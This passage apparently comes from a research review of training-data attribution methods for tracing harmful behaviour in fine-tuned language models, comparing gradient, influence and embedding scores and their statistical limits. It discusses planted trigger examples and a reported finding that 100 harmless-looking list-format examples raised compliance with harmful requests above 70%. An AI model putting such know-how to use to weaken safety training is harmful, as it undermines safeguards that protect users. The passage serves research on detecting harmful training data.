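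Nautiyal then computed a separate gradient for each of a new set of replies and corrected for fluency, since fluent replies were also more likely to contain the token. The gradient's direction gave AUCs of 0.486, 0.624 and 0.629 in the three runs, and its length gave 0.726, 0.524 and 0.737. When the model from the second run wrote another set of replies, the AUC for direction fell from 0.624 to 0.526. The results varied too much for a single run to be reliable.

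The ranking by gradient length is the closest of these experiments to a test of leverage, because leverage under strong damping is proportional to squared gradient length. But these gradients include the reward weighting, so the score is more like self-influence without the curvature. The planted token was also harmless, and it is unclear whether the same would happen with a behaviour with no obvious marker, such as flattery.

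### Form or content

Kim and colleagues found that gradients depended more on answer format than on task at every stage they checked, from early pretraining checkpoints to finished assistants, in models with one to thirteen billion parameters. LESS also favoured a benchmark's own format when the answers were not single letters, selecting worked-out reasoning at 2.4 times its usual rate for one benchmark and short answers at 1.9 times for another. If gradient scores for harmful behaviour work the same way, they might be high for examples that are merely written like the harmful replies.

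Kim and colleagues did not test harmful data, and the objection applies more to some experiments than to others. The career advice examples are all short paragraphs answering similar questions, so a difference in format cannot easily explain why removing one fifth of them helps and removing another fifth makes things worse. The secure and insecure programs are also closely matched. The objection applies much more strongly to the planted examples of Li and colleagues, since their shared openings and visible trigger would be enough to find them.

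The format of training examples can also be a real cause of harmful behaviour. Reddy and colleagues describe an earlier study by He, Xia and Henderson, who selected 100 harmless examples whose gradients resembled those of harmful ones. Many were lists, bullet points or mathematics questions. A model fine-tuned on these 100 examples complied with over 70% of harmful requests, compared with 13% after fine-tuning on 100 random examples. In this case, a gradient score that ranked lists above openly dangerous content would have been right. Kim and colleagues similarly accept that training on the right format often improves benchmark scores, but they object to treating high gradient similarity as evidence of shared meaning.

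Retraining can show whether the selected examples matter, whatever they have in common. To find out why they matter, researchers need data in which form and content vary independently, such as the same bad career advice written both as lists and as paragraphs. None of the experiments on harmful behaviour used such data.

The choice of method also affects which training examples look responsible. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned models. It grouped the methods by the information they use: gradients, the model's internal states, external text embeddings or shared words. Methods from different groups ranked the examples in largely unrelated ways, and this varied little from model to model.

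Even influence functions and plain gradient similarity had almost no rank correlation on average. Yet Schoenegger and Roth could usually use one method's scores to predict which of two documents the other method would rank higher. They fitted the predictor separately for each query, and it could reverse the order, so the two methods probably agree on some queries and give nearly opposite rankings on others. Such a reversal would lead someone tracing harm to confuse the examples that promote a behaviour with those that restrain it. The study involved no harmful behaviour and no retraining, so it cannot show which method is right when they disagree.

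### From a fifth of the data to one example

None of these studies ranked training examples by leverage alone for a harmful behaviour, and none deleted a single example and retrained. None of the scores includes the division by $1-h_i$ either. Many leave out most of the rest of the leave-one-out formula:

| Score | Curvature | Residual | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC influence, Paulo and colleagues | approximate | yes | removing a fifth and retraining |
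| Gradient cosine, Paulo and colleagues | no | direction only | removing a fifth and retraining |
| Compressed gradient similarity, Reddy and colleagues | no | yes | separating labelled code; removing a fifth of Tulu 3 and retraining |
| Concept Influence, Kowal and colleagues | approximate | yes | removing various fractions and retraining |
| Vector filter, Kowal and colleagues | no | no | removing various fractions and retraining |
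| Activations and their gradients, Li and colleagues | no | first token of the reply | finding planted examples |
| Gradient length, Nautiyal | no | yes, with the reward | finding rewarded replies |

Removing the highest-scoring 1,180 pieces of career advice lowered misalignment by about 5 points, or an average of 0.004 points per example. If the rate again varies by one point between runs, detecting an effect that small at two standard errors would take roughly 450,000 training runs with the example and as many without it. Using a smooth query such as a log-probability would probably take far fewer runs, as would fixing the random seed and estimating the effect with MAGIC, but none of these studies tried either on single examples.

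A ranking can pass the group test and still misplace many individual examples. On GPT-2, LoRIF's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.40 with the measured effects of single deletions. If the scores for career advice were equally accurate, and both the scores and the true effects were normally distributed, the highest-scoring fifth would have a clearly above-average effect as a group. But only about 38% of its examples would belong in the true top fifth, and about 27% would have a below-average effect.
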